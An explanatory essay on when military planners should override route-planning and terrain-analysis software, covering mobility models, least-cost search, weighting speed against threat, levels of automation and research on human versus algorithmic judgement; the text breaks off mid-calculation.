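# Human override of automated terrain and route analysis in military planning

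## What does software do when it judges terrain and proposes a route?

Armies use software to work out where their vehicles can go and how fast. It combines data on height, soil, vegetation and water with data on a particular vehicle, grades the ground by how well that vehicle can cross it, and searches for the route that minimises time, risk or effort. These programs are called decision-support systems because they analyse or recommend, while a person formally makes the decision.

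Planners do not always agree with the route the software recommends. Suppose a planner has to get supply trucks to a forward site, and the software recommends a route along a valley floor. She doubts it and would have sent the trucks by a longer road along the ridge. To judge whether her doubt is justified, she needs to know what went into the recommendation. The coloured line on her screen doesn't show whether the route depends on a wrong soil map, a week-old weather reading or a setting that a colleague chose yesterday.

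### Who does the analysis

Terrain analysis means working out how ground, vegetation, water and weather affect movement, cover and observation. The U.S. Army's *Geospatial Engineering* (2024), the doctrine manual for soldiers who specialise in it, defines it as the study of the terrain's properties and how they change over time, with use and in different weather. Analysts sort those properties into six groups: surface drainage, slope and roughness, soils, vegetation, obstacles, and man-made features such as roads. The manual includes algorithms among the analyst's tools but describes the work as "the subjective evaluation of the physical attributes of the terrain" in relation to what vehicles, equipment and people can do. The product therefore already contains some human judgement when the planner first sees it.

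The results feed into intelligence preparation of the battlefield, the staff process in which a headquarters works out how the enemy is likely to act and how its own force can carry out its mission. In its guidance for a new generation of vehicle mobility models, NATO (2021) describes how the staff divide this work. An engineer terrain team evaluates relief, drainage, vegetation and water. The intelligence staff use that evaluation to determine where a force can see and shoot, where it can hide, what blocks it and which approaches are open. Other officers ask their own questions, such as how long a certain truck will need to reach a resupply point, and the commander makes the decision.

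Much of this ends up as a map overlay. Hobin, in *The Case for Geospatial Integration in Brigade Planning & Execution*, distinguishes two versions. Geospatial engineers build the combined obstacle overlay, which shows obstacles, water, surface conditions on and off the road, and cross-country mobility. The modified combined obstacle overlay adds elements from the other staff specialities. These overlays mark ground as go, slow-go or no-go, meaning easy, hard or impossible for the force to cross. Planners look for mobility corridors, which are strips relatively free of obstacles and no-go areas. They join these into avenues of approach, which should be at least 500 metres wide for a company.

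In practice, brigades often fail to complete even the first overlay that doctrine calls for, according to Hobin, an Army geospatial technician who observes and coaches them in exercises. He writes that their geospatial engineers spend most of their time on generic maps, large-format printing and guard duty. This is one observer's opinion, but NATO's survey of more than 60 operational planners also suggests that computed analysis has a modest place in ordinary staff work. All the respondents graded ground as go, slow-go or no-go. Only about 30 per cent actively used a predictive tool to find corridors for manoeuvre, and every one of them relied on experience with vehicles in similar conditions. A planner who weighs her memory of the ground against a computed route is doing what these staffs already do.

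### From soil to speed

Cross-country maps used to be hand-drawn estimates. *Cross Country Mobility (CCM) Modeling Using Triangulated Irregular Networks (TIN)* (Rehrer, Griffin and Renner, 2022) identifies raster analysis as the other traditional method. Raster analysis divides the ground into a grid of cells and gives each cell its own values. Commercial packages now offer this kind of work to any defence organisation. ArcGIS's *Introduction to Military Ground Mobility* describes one that compiles terrain data and analyses trafficability, the ability of a piece of ground to support a given vehicle as it crosses.

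The software starts with elevation data, which it uses to calculate slope. To model how a wheel or track meets the ground, NATO asks for elevation data at least five times finer than the wheel, and ideally ten times. For a wheel one metre across, that means a point every 10 to 20 centimetres. The planners in the survey generally had terrain data at 30 metres. A 30-metre grid is fine enough to show the average steepness of a hillside, but it can miss a ditch that lies within a single cell. In the mid-1990s, Benton, Iyengar and colleagues made the same complaint about 100-metre cells in *Tactical Route Planning*, and listed it among the reasons armies made little use of automated off-road planning.

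The NATO guidance also calls for soil type, density, moisture and temperature, both for about the top 15 centimetres and for the layer beneath, along with surface roughness and land use. The thickness and spacing of stems determine which vegetation a vehicle can push over and which it has to go round. Rivers and lakes are also obstacles. Weather affects movement mostly through rain, which changes the soil's moisture and therefore its strength, and the guidance allows a separate scenario file for such temporary conditions. Software then groups neighbouring cells with the same attributes into terrain units.

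A mobility model turns these attributes into a prediction for one vehicle. Underneath lies a balance of forces:

drawbar pull = tractive effort − sum of motion resistances

Tractive effort is the forward force that tyres or tracks can develop against the ground. The resistances include the flexing of the tyres or tracks, the work of compacting and bulldozing soft soil, stumps and stones, and the pull of gravity down a slope, which equals the vehicle's weight times the sine of the slope angle. A 20-tonne truck climbing a 10 per cent slope therefore needs extra pull equal to the weight of about two tonnes. If the resistances exceed the tractive effort, the truck cannot keep moving and the ground is no-go. Wet clay reduces grip and also increases resistance, because the wheels sink further into it.

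Where the vehicle can move, other factors limit its speed. One of NATO's benchmark tests finds the speed at which vibration delivers six watts of power to the driver's body, and another finds the speed at which a bump jolts the driver at 2.5 g. Engine power and steering on a side slope also limit speed, and the lowest limit applies. The guidance requires software to report the controlling factor along with the result. A planner who learns that soil strength made a cell no-go can ask when anyone last measured the soil, but if the map only marks the cell red, she has no specific reason to question it.

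US Army laboratories developed NATO's older model, the NATO Reference Mobility Model, in the 1960s and 1970s, originally to compare vehicle designs. It handles soft ground using the cone index, a measure of how strongly soil resists a cone-tipped rod pushed into it. Each vehicle has a vehicle cone index, the minimum soil strength it needs to get through. The method is quick to compute but crude. Paramsothy Jayakumar, who co-led the NATO committee on the replacement, told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the old model "was flawed and prone to give incorrect guidance". He had an interest in promoting the replacement, but NATO's own guidance also calls the old model inherently limited and hard to adapt.

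The successor is a standard, not a single program. Software meets it by producing map-based, probabilistic predictions of mobility from map data, a physical model of the vehicle, a model of how soil responds to it, and an explicit treatment of uncertainty. The standard also lists control software for driverless vehicles. In 2021 NATO described such tools as not yet widely developed or fully validated, so a planner may well be using output from an older tool.

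The standard prescribes three summary outputs. Trafficability is either go or no-go for a single pass. Speed-made-good is the highest speed at which the vehicle can cross a terrain unit, given either as one average or as separate figures for travel uphill, downhill and across the slope. Motive efficiency measures energy use. These outputs do not include slow-go, which is a category on the staff's overlay, and someone has to decide the speed or slope at which go becomes slow-go.

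These results hold for one vehicle only. In a notional example from the NATO guidance, a logistics officer must move 30 tons of supplies from the port of Gdansk to resupply points within 60 miles, mostly off-road, and asks which of two trucks is better. The first has a vehicle cone index of 27 and the second 49, so the second needs much firmer soil. The analyst computes a least-cost route for each. The first truck delivers the load to the forward site in 2.5 hours and the second in 4.3.

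### From speed to a route

A route planner, in the sense used here, is software that searches a cost map, a map in which every cell carries a number for the time, risk or effort of crossing it. If time were all that mattered, the cost of a cell would be its width divided by the speed the mobility model allows there. Military planners also care about who might be watching or shooting. Benton and colleagues accordingly defined total cost as a linear combination of a traversal cost and a threat cost, where threat covers enemy weapons, enemy observation posts and ground that would be hard to defend. For a whole route the sum looks like this:

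C = Σᵢ (a·tᵢ + b·rᵢ)

The index i runs over the cells on the route, tᵢ is the time to cross a cell, rᵢ is the threat there, and a and b are weights. The route depends on the shape of the threat as well as its size. If the map represents an enemy position as a cone, with threat rising toward the center, the route may still cross the outer edge when the detour would be long. If the map uses a cylinder that forbids entry, the route stays outside it however much time crossing would save.

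Swedish and Norwegian defence researchers built a more elaborate version. Tolt, Hedström and Asprusten (2019), in *Automatic path planning for improved combat simulation*, combine time with accessibility (the chance of damaging the vehicle or getting stuck), cover from fire, concealment from sight, concealment from hearing, and threat. They designed it to make simulated vehicles in staff exercises move believably, so it illustrates the method and says little about what units carry in the field. The cost of a step from point i to point j is

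C(i,j) = d(i,j) · Σₖ 2^pₖ · wₖ(i,j) / Σₖ 2^pₖ

where d is the distance, wₖ the cost of that step in category k, and pₖ a priority between 0 and 10. Because the priority is an exponent, each extra point doubles the weight of a category. With time at priority 5 and threat at priority 3, time weighs four times as much as threat. Raise threat to 5 and they weigh the same.

Tolt and colleagues concede that choosing sensible parameter values takes thorough testing and detailed knowledge of the parameters, so they packaged the values into profiles with names such as "move", "move cautiously" and "reconnoitre". In their sample maps, "move" keeps to the road despite a threat beside it, "move cautiously" stays away from the threat but still prefers easy ground, and "reconnoitre" leaves the roads for terrain with cover. If a user picks the wrong profile, the software still computes the route correctly,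 but with priorities the user didn't intend.

The search method is old and well understood. Benton and colleagues name Dijkstra's algorithm and A* as the most popular for off-road planning. Dijkstra's algorithm starts at the origin and keeps a running total, such as travel time, for every cell it reaches. At each step it takes the unfinished cell with the lowest total, adds the amount for moving to each neighbour, and records any new total that is lower than the neighbour's previous one. The search ends when the destination has the lowest total among the unfinished cells. A* works the same way but ranks cells by the total so far plus an estimate of what remains, such as the time needed to cover the straight-line distance at the vehicle's top speed. It therefore examines fewer cells that lie in the wrong direction. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining total, A* finds a route with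 as low a total as Dijkstra's.

The grid itself can also distort a route. Most of the planners that Benton and colleagues reviewed move from a cell to one of its eight neighbours. To cross a grid 16 squares long and 8 wide from corner to corner, such a planner needs eight diagonal and eight horizontal moves. The route is 19.3 squares long, 8 per cent longer than the straight line of 17.9. The moves add up to the same length in any order, which is one reason a computed route may include a kink that no driver would take.

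The first of the planner's two routes runs 10 km through the valley, where the software allows 20 km/h, so it takes 30 minutes. The second follows the ridge road for 24 km at 40 km/h and takes 36 minutes. On a grid of 100-metre cells, the valley route is a chain of 100 cells at 18 seconds each, or 1,800 seconds, and the ridge route is a chain of 240 cells at 9 seconds each, or 2,160 seconds. The software picks the valley route because it minimizes only travel time.

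The software picks correctly, given those numbers. Dijkstra's algorithm and A* both guarantee the lowest-cost route on the cost map, but the guarantee holds on the ground only if the map is accurate. Here the valley beats the ridge by six minutes. If the staff had entered a threat that added the equivalent of seven minutes to the valley route, the same search would have returned the ridge with the same guarantee.

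### What someone measured, inferred or chose

The NATO guidance asks for each terrain value to be tagged as measured, inferred, legacy or notional. Measured values come from instruments or surveys, legacy values come from older data files, and notional values are placeholders used when nothing better is available. Many others are inferred from related data. Soil strength is an important example because it has rarely been measured on site, so software commonly estimates it from soil type and recent weather. NATO requires anyone who supplies inferred data to supply the algorithm too, and describes the inference of soil moisture and strength as "a nascent area of research".

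Vehicles can also provide data for inferring terrain conditions. In *Real-time Terrain Analysis for Off-road Autonomous Vehicles*, Lewis, Parameshwaran and colleagues (2025) estimated the roughness of a road from the accelerations of a simulated vehicle's axle. Their method returns a probability distribution rather than a single figure, so a user can see how certain the estimate is. Many of the planners in NATO's survey used a similar approach without statistics, sending a vehicle ahead and looking at the depth of its ruts.

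A live data feed keeps terrain values current, but it doesn't change whether they were measured or inferred. *Army Corps of Engineers Research Supercharges Operational Planning*, by Hammond and Delts, describes a US planning suite that draws current terrain and weather data from the organisations that hold them, so that planners need not copy files by hand. The suite's successor is to work with AI models as well.

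People choose the inputs that no instrument could supply: the weights or the profile, the slope at which ground stops counting as "go" terrain, the assumed enemy positions, and the vehicle on which the calculation is based. They also choose the area to search. In NATO's outline of the process, users first pick broad corridors to limit the data they have to model. The software then cannot propose a road outside those corridors, however good it is.

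Designers also make choices, and these are harder for military planners to see. The route planner that Tolt and colleagues built has no explicit term for weather or season, because they reasoned that a user could largely achieve the effect by adjusting the accessibility and visibility values. SWAP, a Norwegian research prototype that lets officers sketch a plan on a digital map and simulate it, uses the same route planner. Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2019) explain in *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* that SWAP computes the travel time of a single battle tank, and the user has to add the extra time that a unit of several vehicles needs. A companion tool that finds good observation points considers only the height of the ground, so the user has to account for vegetation.

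In the valley example, the two lengths are probably measured, and the 20 km/h is almost certainly inferred. Someone either chose to leave out a threat cost or overlooked it. Her doubt could concern any of these, and who can resolve it depends on which. A planner can check an old soil reading by calling a reconnaissance unit, but the commander has to settle a disagreement about how much danger is worth accepting to save six minutes.

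### Overriding, correcting, and who acts first

If the planner sends the trucks along the ridge anyway, that is an override, a person's decision to replace the software's judgement with their own. In SWAP, the user does this by adding via points, which are places the route must pass through. This does not change the cost map, so the next planner who asks for a route will get the valley again.

She could also make a correction, which means changing the software's data, weights or limits and having it compute again. For example, she might lower the speed on the valley floor, perhaps by editing the cost map directly, and rerun the search. The result could be the ridge, a third route that neither she nor the software had proposed before, or the valley again if her change adds less than six minutes to that route. Unlike an override, which decides where these trucks go today, a correction tests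 whether her reason is strong enough to change the software's answer.

People can rely on such advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Both definitions refer to accuracy, so neither label fits a single decision by itself. To call a planner biased for accepting the valley, or averse for taking the ridge, one needs to know how often the software and the planner are each right on similar ground.

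How much an override demands of her depends on what happens if she does nothing. Seehuus and colleagues use a three-way division from the literature on decision support. A passive system supplies data and leaves the solution to the user, an active one produces solutions, and a cooperative one proposes solutions that the user can modify. For questions of control, a finer scale of five degrees is more useful:

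1. The software offers options. It lists valley and ridge with their times, and the planner picks one.
2. The software proposes one route. The ridge may not appear on the screen at all, so she has to think of it herself.
3. The software acts on approval. It has the movement order ready, and nothing goes out until she agrees.
4. The software acts unless someone vetoes. The order goes out after a set time, and her silence counts as consent.
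5. The software acts alone. She learns about the route afterwards, if she learns about it.

The recommendation can be identical, and equally right or wrong, at all five degrees, but the work required of a person who disagrees changes. At the first degree she can choose the ridge without extra effort, while at the fourth she has to notice the problem, decide what to do and intervene before the time runs out.

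One program can operate at several degrees at once. SWAP proposes a route to the officer at the map, but the simulated units in the same system will follow that route unless they get other instructions, which puts them at the fourth degree. In a demonstration by Tolt and colleagues, the simulated units went further and replanned their own routes without approval whenever they discovered a new enemy. All of this happened in a simulation, where the only consequence of a bad route is a rerun. With real trucks at the fifth degree, the planner can influence the route only through the data, weights and limits that she or someone else set before the software ran.

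## Why do planners want to overrule it?

The planner who prefers the ridge might give any of five reasons. The data behind the valley route may be old, coarse or wrong. The model may leave out something that matters. The software may weigh speed, fuel and danger differently from how her commander would. She may be unable to see why the software chose the valley. Or she may dislike having to answer for a loss on a route she wouldn't have picked.

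All five appear in an old US Army assessment. In *Evaluation of the AirLand Battle Management Advanced Technology Demonstration Prototype Version 1.2*, Riedel, McKeown and colleagues (1994) asked three officers to examine the Avenue of Approach Comparison Tool, which ranked the approaches open to a force or to its enemy. The tool was an interim prototype, so its particular faults reveal little about current software, but the officers' objections are more relevant today than the tool itself.

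### Three officers and a ranking

The tool compared approaches that the user or other software had drawn on the map. It worked from thirteen measurements, such as the length of the approach, the share of it under forest and the share steeper than 5 per cent, and it took several of them from a sample of about 100 points in a terrain database. On each measurement the best approach scored 1, the worst scored 0 and the others fell proportionately in between. The user set weights with sliders running from 1 to 10. Leaving aside the intermediate levels at which the tool grouped its measurements, the total for approach A was

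S(A) = Σₖ wₖ · (xₖ(A) − worstₖ) / (bestₖ − worstₖ)

where xₖ(A) is the approach's value on measurement k and wₖ is the weight. The approach with the highest total ranked first.

Two of the officers observed and coached intelligence staffs in exercises, and the third worked on threats at Fort Leavenworth. Two evaluators interviewed each officer individually for about four hours. The evaluators explained the method with slides and handouts, without running the software. They asked whether the definitions matched doctrine, whether the sampling, scoring and weighting were sound, and whether the officer would use the results. A decision analyst, Leonard Adelman, checked the mathematics separately.

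Two officers had little confidence in the scores and the third had none, although all three were somewhat confident in the weights they had given. Two were unsure whether they would use the ranking, and the third answered "probably". They liked the access to terrain data much better. One said the existing method took six to ten man-hours and that a wait of 30 or 40 minutes for a computed answer would be acceptable.

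The officers mostly agreed, but two judged the method incompatible with doctrine, while the third objected mainly to its terminology. They also differed over key terrain, meaning ground that gives a marked advantage to whoever holds it. One thought a person had to enter it because the judgement is subjective. Another thought the software could use lines of sight to suggest candidates for an analyst to check.

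### Old, coarse and missing data

Rain is the simplest case. If wet soil slows the trucks to below about 16.7 km/h instead of the assumed 20, the valley route takes longer than the ridge's 36 minutes, and the same software with current soil data would have recommended the ridge. A washed-out bridge has the same effect if the detour adds more than six minutes. One of the three officers wanted the database updated regularly to account for a slower change, the growth of towns.

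Coarse data are harder to spot. The comparison tool recorded how much of an approach was forested but not where the forest was. An approach with all its trees in the first half could therefore score the same as one with trees scattered along its whole length, though the difference would matter to a force needing concealment at the far end. The scoring then magnified small errors. Riedel and colleagues point out that giving one approach the maximum score and another the minimum is very misleading if the two differ by 3 per cent and the sampled figures are accurate only to 5 per cent.

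An accident in Lithuania shows how much can depend on one patch of ground. On 25 March 2025, four American soldiers went missing in an armoured recovery vehicle on their way to repair and tow an immobilised vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Three US Soldiers found deceased after M88A2 Hercules recovered* (2025) describes a six-day effort to pull the recovery vehicle out of a peat bog. All four died. Apostrophe, a Ukrainian news site relaying *The New York Times*, reported that the head of a Lithuanian peatland foundation said the bog was unmarked on the map, while a military analyst said the official map showed it.

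The accident is relevant here to terrain knowledge in general, since route software is not known to have played any part in it. If the bog was missing from the map, a planner with local knowledge could have added it. But Stars and Stripes (2025) described the bog as innocuous-looking from ground level, although divers first touched steel about 15 feet down, so someone who had only seen the place might have sent the vehicle the same way.

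### Facts with no place in the model

Sometimes the data are correct but the model cannot account for an important fact. The comparison tool left out bridges. One officer called this a "fatal flaw" because if a sector has only class 30 bridges, "you're not going to be driving tanks across it". (A bridge's class rates the load it can bear.) Adding bridges as a fourteenth measurement would not have solved the problem, because in a weighted sum, good scores for forest and length can make up for a bridge that cannot carry tanks. Riedel and colleagues therefore suggested screening out approaches that fail a minimum requirement before scoring the rest.

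A more recent planner for robotic combat vehicles had a similar gap. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, note that commanders must consider the mission, the enemy, terrain, their own troops, time and civilians. Their proof-of-concept prototype chose routes using three layers of data: obstacles, electromagnetic threats such as jammers, and physical threats such as roadside bombs. The designers expected to add more layers, but the prototype had none for a village whose inhabitants report every passing convoy to the enemy. They also left the abilities of a particular crew to future versions, so a driver on his first night move would have got the same route as a veteran.

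A least-cost search on an unchanged map returns the same route every time, apart from ties, so an enemy who watches two convoys go up a valley can plan for the third. A planner who sends the third along a ridge to avoid being predictable may still agree with every value on the map. Predictability is difficult to add to the map, even as an extra layer, because it depends on which routes the force has already used.

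### Speed, fuel and danger

Suppose now that the planner and the software have the same facts. The staff rate the threat in the valley at 5 and on the ridge at 2. If each point of threat counts as one extra minute, the valley totals 30 + 5 = 35 minutes and the ridge 36 + 2 = 38, so the valley is better. If each point counts as three minutes, the valley totals 45 and the ridge 42. Both calculations are correct. Fuel could favour either route, since the ridge is 14 km longer but soft ground takes more fuel per kilometre.

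Civilian navigation apps are built on the assumption that drivers always want the fastest route. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended*, recorded the trips of 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, and interviewed them about their choices. The drivers took the recommended route when they were in a hurry, but many otherwise preferred familiar roads. They also left recommended routes that didn't account for local context or looked unsuitable for driving. These were commuters choosing for themselves, with far less at stake than a convoy commander. But a driver's priorities could change from day to day, and a military planner's can change between missions in the same way.

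Software can also misapply the priorities it is given. In an example from Riedel and colleagues, approach A is 20 per cent forested and 5 miles long, while approach B is 22 per cent forested and 20 miles long. The user gives forest a weight of 7 and shortness a weight of 3. B gets the full point for forest and A gets the full point for length, so B scores 7 and A scores 3, even though B has only two percentage points more forest and is 15 miles longer. (The report's printed sums swap the two letters, but the flaw is the same.)

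Adelman's remedy was to have users weigh the actual differences between approaches, such as 2 points of forest against 15 miles. He also found that the tool counted the number of roads twice, under two headings, so roads carried more weight than any user had asked for. An officer who rejected approach B might seem to have different priorities from those the software used, when the software had misapplied her own.

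### When both routes are defensible

People disagree about routes even without such a fault. In *Mental model consensus and shifts during navigation system-assisted route planning* (2017), Perelman, Evans and Schaefer studied people and software planning routes together. According to a summary by Perelman and colleagues, a mixed group of people and software generally settled on two to six types of solution. Some human routes matched the software's suggestions, but many did not. Each type might be reasonable, depending on how a planner weighed the criteria that mattered to the mission. The same summary cites a 2012 study by Myer and Lojka in which infantry company commanders, mostly planning by rules of thumb, reached vastly different assessments of the same situation.

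The routes fell into a handful of clusters, which suggests that people were solving a few different versions of the problem. If they had all been looking for one right answer and missing it at random, the routes would probably have been scattered. The clusters aren't proof, because people can also share a mistake. According to the summary, a route might be reasonable under some set of priorities, but that doesn't mean it would have worked as well on the ground.

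Differences in information, like differences in priorities, can make a planner want to overrule the software. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a paper on robots that work with people, considers a robot whose model of its task differs from what its human partner believes that model to be. The best plan under one model may not be the best under the other, so a robot's optimal behavior by its own model can seem inexplicable to the person watching. Similarly, if a planner knows about a hostile village and the software has last night's soil readings, each may choose the best route given its own information, and the two routes can still differ.

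The valley is faster and the ridge is safer, so a sensible planner can choose either. But no weighting of speed and danger could justify a third track that was slower and more dangerous than the ridge and no better in any other respect. A planner who proposed that track would be wrong unless she had a new fact to support it.

### A route without a reason

Officers in the 1994 assessment wanted to be able to brief "why it came out that way". The display gave them ranks and coloured circles, and both were easy to misread. A green circle meant that an approach was the best of those compared on some measurement, but the best could still be bad. The tool also ranked enemy approaches by how well they suited the friendly side. A defending officer would probably look at the approach ranked first to see where the enemy was likely to come, and would find the one the enemy had most reason to avoid.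 If she then rejected the ranking as absurd, it would be because she had misunderstood what it measured.

An interface can hide the route itself as well as the reasons for it. In the work by Perelman and colleagues, the standard display showed only a connection between the start and destination, not the path the vehicle would take between them. Ten civilian employees of the laboratory drew the path they expected the vehicle to take. The area between their path and the true one averaged about 6.2 hectares. When the display showed the full planned route, the average fell to 1.1 hectares, as expected, since the participants only had to trace the route they saw.

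In a second test in the same study, participants saw a route and had to say whether the software had planned it for mobility or to avoid electromagnetic threats, physical threats, or all threats. A chart scoring the route on each criterion improved their performance by about 16 per cent on average. So people could see the whole route on the map and still misjudge its purpose. Participants were not asked whether they would have accepted the route.

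### Having to answer for it

*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (2022) notes that many current algorithms are opaque, yet operators must make the final decision. An intelligence officer has to defend a recommendation to a commander who can question it. One of the three officers objected to the comparison tool's measures of roughness because he could not imagine telling his commander only that the terrain was "very rough for us". Another expected commanders to demand the raw data once they noticed that the tool had exaggerated a small difference.

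A planner's feeling of responsibility, which is separate from her legal responsibility, can lead her either to override the program or to defer to it. She may regret deferring if she doubted the valley route it recommended and the trucks are ambushed there. But if she sends them along the ridge instead and they are ambushed, she will have to explain why she overrode the program, and some planners will accept a route they distrust to avoid that conversation.

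### Which reasons count against the route?

A reason counts against the valley if, supposing it is true, the valley becomes a worse choice than the ridge for this mission. Bad data and missing facts can meet this condition, but not always. For example, if the inexperienced drivers are 20 per cent slower everywhere, the valley takes 37.5 minutes and the ridge 45, so the valley is still faster. If they are 20 per cent slower only off the road, the valley takes 37.5 minutes and the ridge 36, so the planner's fact, though true in both cases, changes the answer only in this one. How likely her facts are to be right depends on what she knows and how recently she learned it.

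A difference in priorities is a reason to overrule the analysis if the priorities are the commander's. If the commander has said that losing a truck is worse than arriving an hour late, a route that saves six minutes by accepting more danger is worse for that mission. A planner who is just more cautious than her commander can make her case to him, but she doesn't yet have a reason to send the trucks another way.

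A missing explanation stops the planner from finding out whether one of the first three reasons applies, but it doesn't make the route worse, since good and bad routes alike can come without one. Suppose she can't tell whether the software included yesterday's rain, and thinks there is one chance in ten that the valley is soft enough to make the trip take two hours. The expected time in the valley is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 39 minutes, three more than on the ridge. Her case for overruling the software now rests on the rain and her estimate of its effect. If she had no such suspicion, the missing explanation would justify a question to the terrain team and little else. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, takes a related view of command systems, which often work opaquely. He argues that transparency is not a sufficient standard for trusting them, and would ask whether a system fits its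 operational environment well enough to support sound judgement.

Being accountable for the result gives a planner good reason to check the valley route more carefully but little reason to prefer the ridge, because it doesn't change either route. Unfamiliarity is nearly as weak a reason to overrule the analysis. A road the planner has never used may be harder for her drivers to follow, and that is a fact about the mission, but her own unease about the road is not.

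Complaints that sound like habit can, however, reflect real differences between the tool and doctrine. One of the three officers asked, "Why keep inventing new terms and new classifications?" The tool measured "choke points" as the percentage of slow-go ground, whereas doctrine uses the term for places where an approach narrows. An officer who gave choke points a high weight, meaning narrow places, would have marked down approaches for being slow instead. The officers also objected to counting any slope above 5 per cent against an approach, when doctrine treated slopes up to 30 per cent as go. This difference could have changed the ranking.

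The planners who know a subject best may also be the least inclined to ask a machine about it. In four planning exercises during 2024 and 2025, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a large language model, a program that answers written requests with text. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report from surveys and usage records that students were more likely to use it outside their own expertise. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when assigned as a sustainment or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they saw little need for it and often found its output redundant.

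This was a text tool, not a route planner, and choosing not to consult software is milder than overruling it. The last exercise also had much bigger staffs, so students had more colleagues to ask, and Chapa and Cantu found that students often turned to one another instead of the tool. Their explanation is that such models do better on general knowledge than on specialist questions, which would make the specialists' indifference sensible, but the specialists' confidence in their own expertise would produce the same pattern. The college did not judge success by the quality of the plans, so the usage figures can't show whether the specialists were right to do without the tool.

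## When is the planner more likely to be right than the software?

In most comparisons, a simple formula predicts at least as well as an experienced professional. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in 1954, mostly between clinical psychologists and statistical models. The models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* cites a later review of 136 studies, in which the formula did better in about half, the professional did better in only 8, and the rest showed no difference. That review covered outcomes such as job turnover and throat infections but excluded others such as the weather, so it is weak evidence about predicting mud. Even so, a planner who disagrees with the software should be able to name an advantage she has over it.

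### A fact the formula lacks

Meehl also described a case in which anyone would be right to drop the formula. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it, but anyone sensible would now expect him to stay at home.

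The planner is more likely to be right when she knows a decisive fact that the software lacks, such as the collapse of a bridge on the valley route. She can verify the collapse with a phone call or a photograph, and the trucks can't cross without the bridge, whatever the soil is like. Her belief that the valley gets soft in March is a much weaker reason to override the software, which may already have lowered its speeds for March rain. If it has, she would be allowing for the same rain twice.

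Meehl warned that people too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact missing from the formula that justifies overriding it. Nearly every convoy has something unusual about it, such as a new driver or a rumour from the last unit, and it can look decisive to someone who already dislikes the route. Suppose the software recommends the valley 100 times and is wrong 5 times because it lacks some fact. The planner catches 4 of the 5 errors, but she also overrides 20 of the 95 sound recommendations because of facts that look just as decisive. Only 4 of her 24 overrides are right, and the convoys take the wrong route 21 times, compared with 5 if she had never intervened.

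People who work with algorithms often act on facts the algorithm lacks. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, where roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context outside the algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), also on college advising, found "suggestive (though not confirmatory)" evidence that students did better because of such discretion. However, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also cites research by Sele and Chugunova, which found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

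### What practice can teach

A driver may feel that a field won't hold her truck without being able to say why. Kahneman had run experiments that exposed flaws in intuitive judgement, and Klein had done field studies of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust such a feeling, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions. The first is that the surroundings are regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The second is that the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

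A driver who crosses the same ground every week is well placed to learn to judge it, because the soil behaves in much the same way each time it gets wet and she finds out within seconds whether her wheels are sinking. After a year she has made about 50 crossings, and she may recognise a soft patch by the colour of the grass without being able to say what she noticed. A staff officer who landed in the country last week has had no such practice there. He may have learned his cues on sandy soil at home, and they can mislead him on peat or clay. He also gets poor feedback, because other people drive the routes he plans, and he may hear about a track only when a truck gets stuck on it.

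Even a new officer can justifiably overrule the software when he has decisive information that it lacks. For example, if an engineer has just told him that a bridge is down, he doesn't need intuition about the ground to act on the report.

A judgement can be right even when the person making it can't explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified a range of signs, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A terrain team could interview a driver in the same way, asking about particular places where she turned back and what she saw there.

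People can feel sure of their judgment even when they have no skill. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and interviews. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how well he would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel certain. A planner's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she is right. Her commander would learn more by asking how often she has crossed this ground, in what vehicle, and how she learned of her mistakes.

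Skill in one part of a job doesn't guarantee skill in the rest. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that found expertise among soil judges and photo interpreters but poor performance among experienced intelligence analysts. A route decision involves all three kinds of work. A truck driver may be an excellent judge of whether her truck can cross a valley but no better than anyone else at guessing whether the enemy is watching it. Even her knowledge of the ground applies to her truck, and she may never have seen what a 60-ton tank does to the same track.

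A planner's feedback can also be one-sided. If she always takes the ridge after rain, she never learns whether the valley was passable, and she might avoid it for years because of one bad experience. People can even create the evidence for their own hunches. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. A unit that tests a suspect track by sending tanks down it may churn it into mud and conclude that the suspicion was right.

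To be reliable, an algorithm needs an adequate list of variables, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Well-surveyed ground in peacetime comes close to meeting these conditions. After a month of shelling and heavy traffic, the old soil map is no longer accurate, and a driver who crossed the field yesterday is more likely to be right than the software. If nobody has crossed it recently, neither the software nor the staff has much information to use. Algorithms tend to do better than people where the cues are weak and noisy, largely because they apply the same rule every time.

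### How sure does she need to be?

Even a planner who is wrong more often than the software can be right to overrule it, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Following a recommendation that is wrong is an incorrect acceptance. Overriding one that is right is an incorrect rejection. The valley takes 30 minutes and the ridge 36. Suppose that a convoy which bogs down in the valley loses another 120 minutes before it gets moving again. If p is the chance of bogging, the expected times in minutes are

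valley = 30 + 120p

ridge = 36

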